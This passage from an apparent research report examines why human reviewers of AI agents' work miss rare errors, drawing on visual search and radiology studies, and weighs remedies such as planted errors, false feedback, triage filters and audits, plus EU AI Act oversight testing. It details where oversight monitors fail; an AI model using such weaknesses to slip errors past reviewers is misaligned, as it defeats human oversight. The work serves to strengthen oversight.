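| Radiologists | Prevalence, readers and information | Stricter in ordinary screening | Higher in ordinary screening, probably for other reasons | Not compared |
| Non-experts looking for cancers | The aid's message | Stricter when the aid raises no alarm | No significant overall change | Not compared |
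| People approving agents' actions | Information shown | Less strict with more information, at least on paper | Higher with more information | Longer with more information |
| AI models reviewing AI output | Length of the trace | Readier to reject with longer traces | Little change, with hits at ceiling | Not compared |
| An AI model reviewing AI drafts | The error rate it was told | No sign of a change | No sign of a change | Fewer lookups when told errors are rare |

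Prevalence differed only in the rows from visual search and radiology. None of the studies of people reviewing agents deliberately varied how often the agent made errors. These studies show that reviewers often lean toward accepting flawed work, but not that this tendency grows as errors become rarer.

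## Whether planting known errors and other remedies restore detection

If people miss errors because errors are rare, they should miss fewer when errors seem more common. An employer could add known errors to the work, tell reviewers that they are missing a lot, or remove most of the correct items before review. Vision researchers have tried versions of the first two, and airports already put pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

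A remedy can be worthwhile even if it only lowers the criterion. In the earlier example with 20 errors among 1,000 items, moving the reviewer's criterion halfway back to the midpoint would raise the errors caught from 3 to 10 and the false alarms from 2 to 24. Each extra error caught would add a little over three false alarms, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. A remedy that raised sensitivity could catch more errors without adding false alarms, and one that increased checking effort would take more time instead.

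### Fictional threats in X-ray images

Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require it. When a screener detects the threat, the system immediately identifies it as fictional. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take remedial training, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

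The evidence that the system helps screeners find real threats is limited. Becker and his colleagues cite research by Catchpole and others in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said it made the job more engaging. But the system makes threats seem more common, trains screeners, and scores them, and any of these could have improved detection. Outside researchers can't easily investigate further because the system's performance data are classified.

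A high score on fictional threats may also overstate how well a screener detects real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that the projected images sometimes look unrealistic because of visual artefacts or implausible placement. A screener could learn to recognise the artefacts. Similarly, a reviewer could learn to recognise planted errors in an agent's work if, for example, the person who writes them has a different style from the agent.

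### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007 Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, these included having two people search together, forcing slower answers, adding a common target alongside the rare one and putting several targets in one display. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback.

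*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports slightly more favourable results for common targets. When people were looking for any tool, frequently appearing tools helped them find rarer ones. But a water bottle that appeared on 44% of trials did not help them find a gun that appeared on 1%.

In the burst experiment, observers searched 1,000 simulated X-ray images of luggage at 2% prevalence without feedback. Among these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images in which half the bags contained a target and observers learned whether each answer was right. Observers then missed rare targets at no higher a rate than frequent ones. They also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts lowered their criterion without making them better at telling targets from harmless objects.

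The method also took time, since ten blocks of 40 add 400 images to every 1,000. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, describes the design as one block of 40 before every 200 images, which would halve the extra work. Even then, Miyazaki doubts that airport staff would have time for it. Chen and Howe add that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials.

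Wolfe and colleagues later used a burst of frequent threats in their 2013 study of 125 newly trained airport screeners. The screeners searched five sets of bags, and threats were rare in all but the fourth. In that set, half the bags contained a threat and screeners got full feedback. They detected threats better in the fourth set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again.

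According to Chen and Howe, the screeners' sensitivity rose as well, and the same happened in a study that used bursts with cytologists. That would make bursts more useful to professionals than the 2007 experiment suggests. But the screeners had practised on three sets before the burst and then got feedback on many threats, so they may have learned what threats look like. If so, the employer might get the same gain in sensitivity from a separate training course.

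### Planting targets one at a time

Becker and his colleagues tested whether planted targets work as well when scattered through the session, as they are at airports. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Each did 250 ordinary trials at 10% prevalence, once with no additions and once with 50 extra trials that gave feedback. For half the students, the extra trials came in one burst. For the rest, they were scattered and always contained a T. Both versions raised the hit rate on the ordinary trials, with no reliable difference between them. Students also took about 0.2 seconds longer to answer "nothing there".

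In the second experiment, where participants looked for either a T or an O, planting only one of the letters improved detection of that letter but not the other. The improvement for each letter grew with its share of the planted targets.

Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested why. Planted targets raised the overall hit rate from 68% to 76%, but people looked at no more objects before answering "nothing there". They looked first at objects that resembled the target they had met most often, so they were less likely to stop before reaching it. In a fourth experiment, planted targets improved detection even without feedback, but only for the type the researchers planted often. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making a particular target seem more common.

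They also suggest that planted targets may raise sensitivity, because hits rose while false alarms did not. This is uncertain, since false alarms were too rare to calculate d′. If people's false-alarm rate was 1% before, a lower criterion alone could raise hits from 68% to 76% while raising false alarms only to 1.8%. In the third experiment, that increase would be about one more false alarm per person, which the study could easily have missed.

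Planted targets do not have to match real ones exactly. In the 2007 burst experiment, people improved even though the guns and knives in the bursts differed from those in the ordinary trials. But an employer who plants misspelt file names in an agent's work should not expect reviewers to get better at noticing wrong recipients, and no employer can plant a kind of failure they have not thought of.

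### Catch trials or a second reader

In breast screening, checking for planted cancers takes time from other work. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe asked whether it would be better to have one person instead of two read each image first, and to use the time saved for extra images that always contained a target, which they called catch trials.

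They tested the idea on volunteers without medical training. Targets appeared in 4% of the ordinary images, and catch trials raised the overall share to 44%. The volunteers knew about the catch trials and their purpose, as radiologists would have to. The target was a faint letter T in one experiment and a fuzzy disk that resembled a tumour in the other.

Catch trials lowered the criterion in both experiments, and hits probably rose. The first experiment gave weak evidence of better sensitivity, with odds of about 3 to 1 that d′ was higher than with double reading. The second gave no such evidence, with odds slightly below even. False alarms in the second experiment nearly tripled to about 20%, which Chen and Howe judged too high for a screening service. They did not recommend a clinical trial.

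The comparison was with a second reader rather than with one unaided reader, so the result does not show that catch trials don't work. The experiment also had only 13 or 14 first readers in each condition, too few to rule out a useful difference in sensitivity. It shows that people can shift their criterion even when they know that most of the targets they see are artificial, so an employer might not have to deceive reviewers.

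Findings differ on how much a second reader helps. Wolfe's group found in 2007 that when one searcher missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too. Kunar and colleagues found in 2021 that double reading reduced misses at low prevalence.

### Telling reviewers that they miss too much

An easier way to make targets seem common is to tell reviewers they missed targets that were not there. Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search*, told observers that they had missed a target on 20% of the trials where they had correctly reported no target. Hits and false alarms both rose, which points to a lower criterion. They suggest that observers try to keep misses and false alarms equal, so invented misses would make them accept more false alarms.

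This could easily go too far. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 sees 1,000 items with 20 errors and follows that rule exactly. With honest feedback, they catch 8 errors and raise 12 false alarms. If the employer also reports 20% of their correct acceptances as misses, they catch 17 errors but raise about 165 false alarms, or about 17 more false alarms for each extra error caught. Real reviewers would probably react less strongly, but the employer can't easily control how strongly they react.

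Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tested milder feedback and several ways of motivating people. Participants had no medical training, and targets appeared on 4% of trials. The table compares each group of 20 with a control group.

| What participants were told or asked to do | Images | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
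|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told that they missed about 40% of cancers and most people missed 20% | Mammograms | Fewer | More | No reliable change | Lower |
| Told the same, and that they raised too many false alarms | Mammograms | No reliable change | More | No reliable change | Lower |
| Signed a pledge to search as well as they could | Letters | Fewer | No reliable change | Higher | No reliable change |
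| Signed the same pledge | Mammograms | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Read about the medical importance of the task | Mammograms | Fewer | No reliable change | No reliable change | Lower |

The second row shows what can happen when an employer demands fewer errors of both kinds, although a shift in criterion alone can't reduce both. Participants in the first two rows also spent longer on images without a cancer, but their sensitivity did not measurably improve. Participants in a separate group, who were told that they missed fewer cancers than most people, performed about the same as the control group.

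Stressing the task's importance worked best for mammograms, since misses fell without a detectable rise in false alarms. But with 20 people per group, a modest rise could have gone unnoticed. These experiments show that motivation can reduce misses when targets are rare, but they don't show whether it narrows the gap in misses between rare and common targets, because none included a condition with frequent targets.

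### Cameras and rewards

Miyazaki's experiment on being filmed did include that comparison. Ninety-seven students searched for tools that appeared at three prevalence rates, with and without two video cameras pointed at them.

| Prevalence | Missed without cameras | Missed with cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 16.5% |
| 2% | 33.4% | 30.7% |

The cameras reduced misses slightly overall (p = 0.047), but rarity increased them about as much with cameras as without. At 2% prevalence, filming narrowed a 27-point gap by less than 3 percentage points. Miyazaki attributes the improvement to a lower criterion. But c fell by only about 0.05, and d′ rose by about 0.09, which was just short of significance, so the data do not clearly distinguish a lower criterion from higher sensitivity.

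Rewards can change the relative value of a hit and a false alarm, which changes the ideal criterion. In Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people looked for three possible targets that appeared at different rates. When rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. The prevalence effect shrank but did not disappear. The points counted only toward a £25 lottery, so larger rewards might do more, although the paper cites conflicting evidence from earlier studies on whether rewards help at all.

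The equivalent for an agent's reviewer would be to pay more for catching a wrong recipient than for catching a misspelling. This could direct attention toward severe errors, but, as in the contract models discussed earlier, the bonus would still have to grow very large as those errors became rarer.

### Making people search more thoroughly

Making people look for longer has mostly not helped them find rare targets in visual search, though it should if they miss those targets because they stop too soon. Forced delays did not remove the low-prevalence effect, and neither did showing half the objects first and the rest a second later. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports several experiments in which software showed people where they had looked. This feedback helped in one experiment, but in the others it made no difference or made performance worse.

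Changing the question people answer has worked better. Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, asked people to pick the object most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target was present. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect but, as Becker and colleagues point out, it also makes people pick something in every harmless bag. When Gillies and Kosovicheva also asked whether the chosen object was a target, the effect returned.

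A manager could similarly ask reviewers to name the most doubtful step in each of an agent's tasks. This might make them look at steps they would otherwise skip, though visual search displays give little chance to test that. Reviewers would still have to decide whether to flag the step, and could still set their criterion too high.

### Planting errors in an agent's work

The experiments on bursts, planted targets and false feedback described above used letters, photographs and X-rays, not agent work. *EduPanel* and *Looks Fine to Me* planted errors to measure how well people caught them, but didn't test whether planted errors improved detection of real ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved more silent defects right after a visible failure, which is the closest evidence. This result would fit a brief burst effect, but it comes from very few tasks.

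Planting also requires a lot of extra work when real errors are rare. To raise the share of flawed items from p to a target share t, an employer has to add

(t − p) / (1 − t)

planted errors for each real item. At a real error rate of 2%, reaching 10% takes 89 additional flawed items per 1,000 real ones, reaching 20% takes 225, and reaching 50% takes 960. An employer could save time by altering real items instead of adding new ones, but would then have to reverse every planted error before anyone used the work.

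Planted errors could also make reviewers check more, particularly if their employer scores them on catching the errors. A programmer who runs a decisive test on only half of an agent's tasks might run it on more of them. But planted errors would not help a reviewer who runs the wrong tests, unless they learned from the feedback which test would have exposed the error.

### Sending people only the suspicious items

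Triage raises the prevalence of errors among the items a person reviews without adding any errors. An automated filter checks every item and sends only the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 items, 20 of them flawed, and the filter catches 80% of the errors but also flags 10% of the sound items. The reviewer then sees 16 flawed items and 98 sound ones, so 14% of the items reviewed are flawed. The other 4 errors pass unreviewed.

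Whether the reviewer then catches more errors depends on how hard the referred items are to judge. The table is based on the assumptions that misses and false alarms are equally bad and that the reviewer uses the ideal criterion for the prevalence they face.

| What the reviewer sees | Reviewer's d′ | Errors caught, of 20 | Sound items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 items | 2 | 3 | 2 |
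| The 114 referred items | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| The 114 referred items | 1.5 | 5 | 2 |
| The 114 referred items | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the reviewer distinguishes flawed from sound items as well as before, triage nearly triples the number of errors caught. But the sound items that a filter flags for review may also look suspicious to the reviewer. If d′ drops to 1, the reviewer catches fewer errors with triage than without it.

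Triage has a clearer benefit if the main problem is effort. In Lijo's checking model, with the same time values as before, a reviewer who faces all 1,000 items should spend 4.3 minutes on each, about 72 hours in total, and will find between 11 and 12 errors. A reviewer who faces only the 114 referred items should spend 14 minutes on each, about 27 hours in total, and will find 15 of the 16 errors. Triage then saves time and catches more errors, provided the reviewer knows how common errors are among the referred items.

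Triage limits the hit rate to the filter's own, here 80%, however good the reviewer is. A reviewer who would catch 84% of errors when judging every item would catch only 67% after the filter, if their hit rate on the referred items stayed the same. The errors the filter misses may also be the most serious. For example, if the filter and the agent use similar language models, both may misread the same instruction.

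Yan's permission study tested triage with people supervising an agent. There was no sign that the higher error rate among the actions referred to them made them more likely to object, though each person made only ten decisions.

Employers also need to check some of the items that the filter passes, or they won't know how many errors it misses. In the example, 886 items pass, and 4 of them are flawed. Someone who audited 100 of these items at random and recognised every error would still find none of the 4 about 62% of the time.

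## How to measure detection at realistic error rates

No study has deliberately varied how often an agent errs while people review its work, probably largely because doing so would take too much of participants' time. If 2% of items contain an error, a participant has to review 1,000 items to see 20 errors. At five minutes an item, that takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks. Even then, a measured hit rate of 50% would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or 11 percentage points, so that person's true rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

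### Many people with one error each

A researcher who only needs the average hit rate of a group can spread the errors over many people. If n reviewers meet k errors each, the standard error of their average hit rate H is given by

SE² = [s² + (H(1 − H) − s²)/k] / n

where s is the standard deviation of true hit rates among reviewers. The table assumes that H is 50% and s is 15 points. Each design takes 10,000 reviews and includes 200 errors.

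| Reviewers | Items each | Errors each | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 20 | ±11 points |
| 50 | 200 | 4 | ±8 points |
| 200 | 50 | 1 | ±7 points |

Giving 200 people a run of sound work and then a single error is more efficient than showing more errors to the same ten people, because more errors do not average out the differences between those ten and everyone else. This design also avoids the risk that a reviewer who notices the first error in a longer session will be on guard for the next.

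The single-error design can't show whether any particular reviewer is good. It also needs many people. If rarity lowers the hit rate from 84% to 68%, a study needs about 110 people at each error rate to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

The choice of errors adds uncertainty that the table leaves out. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of participants who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75% across six defects. If hit rates for different errors have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an average over six errors has a standard error of about 10 points as an estimate for errors in general, however many people take part. Using the same errors at every error rate removes most of this uncertainty from the comparison between error rates, but not from the hit rates themselves.

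### Short reviews and field audits

Short reviews make long runs practical. People took 16 to 39 seconds per permission request in the study by Hossain and colleagues, so 1,000 requests would take a reviewer between four and eleven hours. But a 16-second review includes almost no checking that a reviewer could skip, so such a study could detect a stricter criterion but would provide little evidence about reviewers who stop running tests.

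An employer can also measure detection in ordinary work by having someone recheck a random sample of the items that reviewers accepted. Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 items with 200 errors, catch 100 of the errors and accept 9,700 items. An auditor who rechecks 1,000 accepted items and finds 10 errors can estimate that reviewers missed about 97. The 95% interval runs from 47 to 178 missed errors, which corresponds to a hit rate between 36% and 68%.

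The advantage of an audit is that the errors, the stakes and the reviewers' expectations are all real. But auditors miss errors too. If this auditor noticed only 80% of them, the estimated hit rate would be 56% instead of 50%. The estimate would be even less accurate if auditors and reviewers overlook the same kinds of error.

An audit alone can't show how much rarity contributes to the misses. To measure this, the employer would have to show the flawed items again in a session where errors are common, as Evans and her colleagues did with mammograms. The session would have to include errors that reviewers caught as well as errors they missed, because most misses are partly due to chance, and people would do better on the missed items the second time even if prevalence had no effect. The employer would also have to give each missed error from the audit a weight of about ten, because the auditor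 rechecked only about a tenth of the accepted work.

### Why small counts distort d′ and c

A reviewer who is given only one error has a hit rate of either 0 or 1, so d′ and c always need a correction. One common correction is (hits + 0.5)/(N + 1), where N is the number of errors. With one error, it changes a hit rate of 1 to 0.75 and a hit rate of 0 to 0.25. Caruso and colleagues used another standard correction in their meta-analysis, which replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N). With one error, this correction gives 0.5 for both a hit and a miss, so it can't distinguish them, though it is reasonable for 20 errors.

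The first correction can create a false low-prevalence effect. Suppose reviewers catch 84% of errors and wrongly flag 2.3% of sound items at every error rate, which gives a d′ of 3 and a c of 0.5. If each reviewer sees 25 errors, the average of their corrected scores is close to those values. If each reviewer sees only one error, the average d′ drops to about 2.5 and the average c rises to about 0.8, even when the false-alarm rate is known exactly. A study comparing the two groups would find a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity in the one-error group, although the reviewers behaved identically.

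Researchers can avoid most of this by pooling, which means adding up the hits and errors of all 200 people and calculating one d′ and one c for the group. Pooling has a smaller bias, because it treats people with different criteria as one person with inconsistent judgment. If every reviewer has a d′ of 2 but their criteria have a standard deviation of 0.5, the pooled d′ is about 1.8. A condition that makes people's criteria vary more would therefore seem to lower their sensitivity.

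Hierarchical models deal with this by estimating the group's averages and the differences between people together. They keep the usual signal detection formulas but let d′ and c vary from person to person around a group average, and they can also allow some errors to be harder to detect than others. The estimate for someone who encountered only one error is pulled strongly toward the group average. However, a single hit or miss per person contains no information about how much people differ in detecting errors, so the estimate of that variation depends on the model's assumptions.

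Researchers can get more information from each error by asking reviewers to rate how suspicious each item looks, for example from 1 to 6, rather than only accept or flag it. Each cut-off on the scale is then a separate criterion with its own hit and false-alarm rates. Plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a line with a slope of 1 if the two bell curves are equally wide. In the earlier example, where the curve for flawed items was 1.5 times as wide, the slope would be about 0.67, a sign that the standard d′ would be unreliable.

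Ratings also help explain misses. If reviewers rate the errors they accept as more suspicious than the sound items they accept, they noticed something, and a lower criterion would catch more errors. If the ratings are the same, a lower criterion would mostly add false alarms. But people may use the scale differently when errors are rare, and having to rate every item may make them check more carefully than they would at work.

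### An experiment to separate the four views

The four explanations of missed errors predict different effects from changing the error rate, feedback and checking. An experiment could plant errors in 50%, 10% or 2% of items, give feedback after every judgment or not at all, and make checking required or optional. Combining these gives 12 conditions.

Each participant would review 50 short tasks completed by a scripted agent, and 25, 5 or 1 of them would contain an error, depending on the condition. Near the end, every participant would see one critical error from a fixed set of 20. In the 2% conditions, this would be the only error. The main comparison would use only the critical errors, and each would appear equally often in every condition so that differences in difficulty cancel out.

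Everyone should first study the same labelled examples, because participants at a 50% error rate would otherwise get far more practice at recognising errors. The examples are better presented in a tutorial than in practice trials, because Tai and colleagues found that expectations from training can persist after the error rate changes. For the same reason, each person should work at only one error rate.

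In the required-checking conditions, participants would have to open certain records and test results before they could answer. Those records and results would need to include the evidence that exposes each critical error, without pointing it out. In the optional conditions, participants could choose which of the same records and results to open.

The table shows what each explanation predicts as the error rate falls from 50% to 2%. Review time means time spent on sound items that the reviewer accepts.

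| Explanation | c | d′ | False alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity makes reviewers lean toward "fine" | Rises in all conditions | No change | Fall | Little change with required checking |
| The effect depends on feedback and expectation | Rises with feedback; little change or a fall without it | No change | Fall with feedback; steady or rising without it | Little change with required checking |
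| Reviewers check less | Rises only when checking is optional | Falls when checking is optional, unless reviewers skip only items that look safe | Steady or falling when checking is optional | Falls when checking is optional |
| Reviewers never see the evidence | Little change, but lower with required checking at every error rate | Little change, but higher with required checking at every error rate | Little change | Little change |

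The conditions without feedback separate the first two explanations if participants have no other way to learn the error rate. Researchers should ask all participants at the end how common they thought errors were. If people without feedback realized errors were rare and still kept the same criterion, expectation alone would not explain the effect.

Comparing required with optional checking helps distinguish the other two explanations. If people mainly check less when errors are rare, required checking should help a lot at a 2% error rate and much less at 50%. If people run the wrong checks however common errors are, required checking should help about as much at 50% as at 2%. A log of which records and tests each person opened would show directly whether they had the decisive evidence, though someone can open a record without reading it.

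More than one explanation could be correct. For example, if rarity both raises the criterion and reduces checking, requiring checks would shrink the drop in the hit rate but not remove it. To tell whether the remaining drop was a mistake or a sensible response, researchers would have to set the payoffs for misses and false alarms to calculate the ideal criterion.

With 200 people in each condition, the experiment needs 2,400 participants and, at two minutes a task, about 4,000 hours of reviewing. The difference in hit rates between two error rates, averaged over the other conditions, would then have a margin of error of about ±5 percentage points. Whether feedback changes that difference is the more important question, but that estimate would have a margin of about ±10 points, so the experiment could miss a modest effect. Dropping the 10% conditions would reduce the sample by 800 people but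 leave only two error rates to compare.

A third kind of feedback, in which people learn the truth only about the items they flag, would also be worth adding because it is closer to what agent reviewers experience. It would require another 1,200 participants. Even this version would last under two hours per person, so it couldn't show how months of reviewing a reliable agent's work affect a reviewer.

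### What studies should report

Most studies can't run 12 conditions, but they can report enough for others to compare their results. Caruso and colleagues, who had to leave out many results for lack of data, ask researchers to share accuracy data for individual trials. For studies of agent review, the most useful details are these:

- The share of flawed items that reached the reviewer, after any filtering, and whether an item was a step, an action or a whole task.
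- What participants heard about the error rate, in the exact words, and what they believed it was at the end.
- Which outcomes participants got feedback on, and how soon.
- How many sound items each participant saw and how many they flagged.
- Time spent on accepted sound items, separately from time spent on flawed ones, and which evidence participants opened.
- Where the errors came from, and how planted errors compare with the agent's natural ones in kind, severity and difficulty.

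Researchers could test whether planted errors are distinguishable from natural ones by mixing the two and asking specialists to guess which are which. If specialists can tell them apart, reviewers may learn to as well. A study that includes some natural errors can also report a separate hit rate for each kind, although it can only count natural errors that somebody has found.

### Testing oversight under the AI Act

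Companies face the same measurement problem under the EU's AI Act. Its oversight rules cover high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medicine, so they could apply to an agent that screens job applicants but probably not to one that divides up an office budget. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to monitor the system, including for anomalies, and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, but it sets no minimum hit rate.

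*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of tests with checklists at one end. A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether overseers have been trained. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers questions of this type, such as whether more than one person oversees each case. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check that an operator can take control at any time. A company could meet all of these requirements even if its overseers accepted every output without reading it.

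Empirical tests are at the other end. Overseers monitor a system for a set period, and researchers record whether the overseers detect wrong outputs, intervene and override them. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, calls for a test of each high-risk application. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list error detection among the possible measures and mention plans for a software toolkit to make oversight testable.

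Langer and colleagues warn that empirical tests are expensive, need specialist skills and may not transfer from one setting to another. They suggest that a company could start with a checklist and run an empirical test if the result is unclear. But a company can pass a checklist while its overseers miss most errors, so the harm a missed error could cause would be a better reason to require a test.

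They do not specify how often errors should occur in such a test, which affects both the number of items needed and the result. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a company's overseers catch more than 80% of errors, and they actually catch 90%. To have an 80% chance of passing, the company needs to test them on about 80 errors. That takes 160 items if half are flawed and 4,000 if 2% are. The company would save a lot of work by testing at 50%, and its overseers would probably also score higher.

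European technical standards could settle the matter, because a company that follows an officially approved standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

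The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the version published by Germany's standards body, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. Its contents list includes clauses on retrospective review, continuous monitoring and testing for automation bias. The drafters may change it before it goes through the required formal vote, publication and approval by the European Commission. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2025) think standards under the Act are unlikely to set numerical thresholds, because AI systems and their uses vary too much. If so, companies and auditors will probably have to choose the error rate themselves.

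Other guidance is also provisional. The international draft *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025) was open for comment until February 2026. Spain's AI supervision agency offers practical recommendations for use until the European standards are ready (AESIA, 2025).

A test should use the error rate that overseers face at work, counted in the same unit. Article 14 gives some support for this, since it requires oversight measures to fit the risks and the context of use. A company that sells an AI system may not know the rate in advance, because it depends on the customer's tasks. The company could test at one high and one low rate and publish both results. If it can test only at the high rate, it should tell customers that the same overseers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. Either way, the test needs a limit on false alarms, or overseers could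 pass by flagging everything.

Companies that use the system could measure detection during normal work by planting unannounced errors, provided the overseers have agreed to this in advance. Adding one planted error for every 100 real items raises a 2% error rate to only about 3%. A team that reviews 500 items a week would receive 80 planted errors in 16 weeks. Companies should repeat the test after major updates, even those that make the system more reliable.
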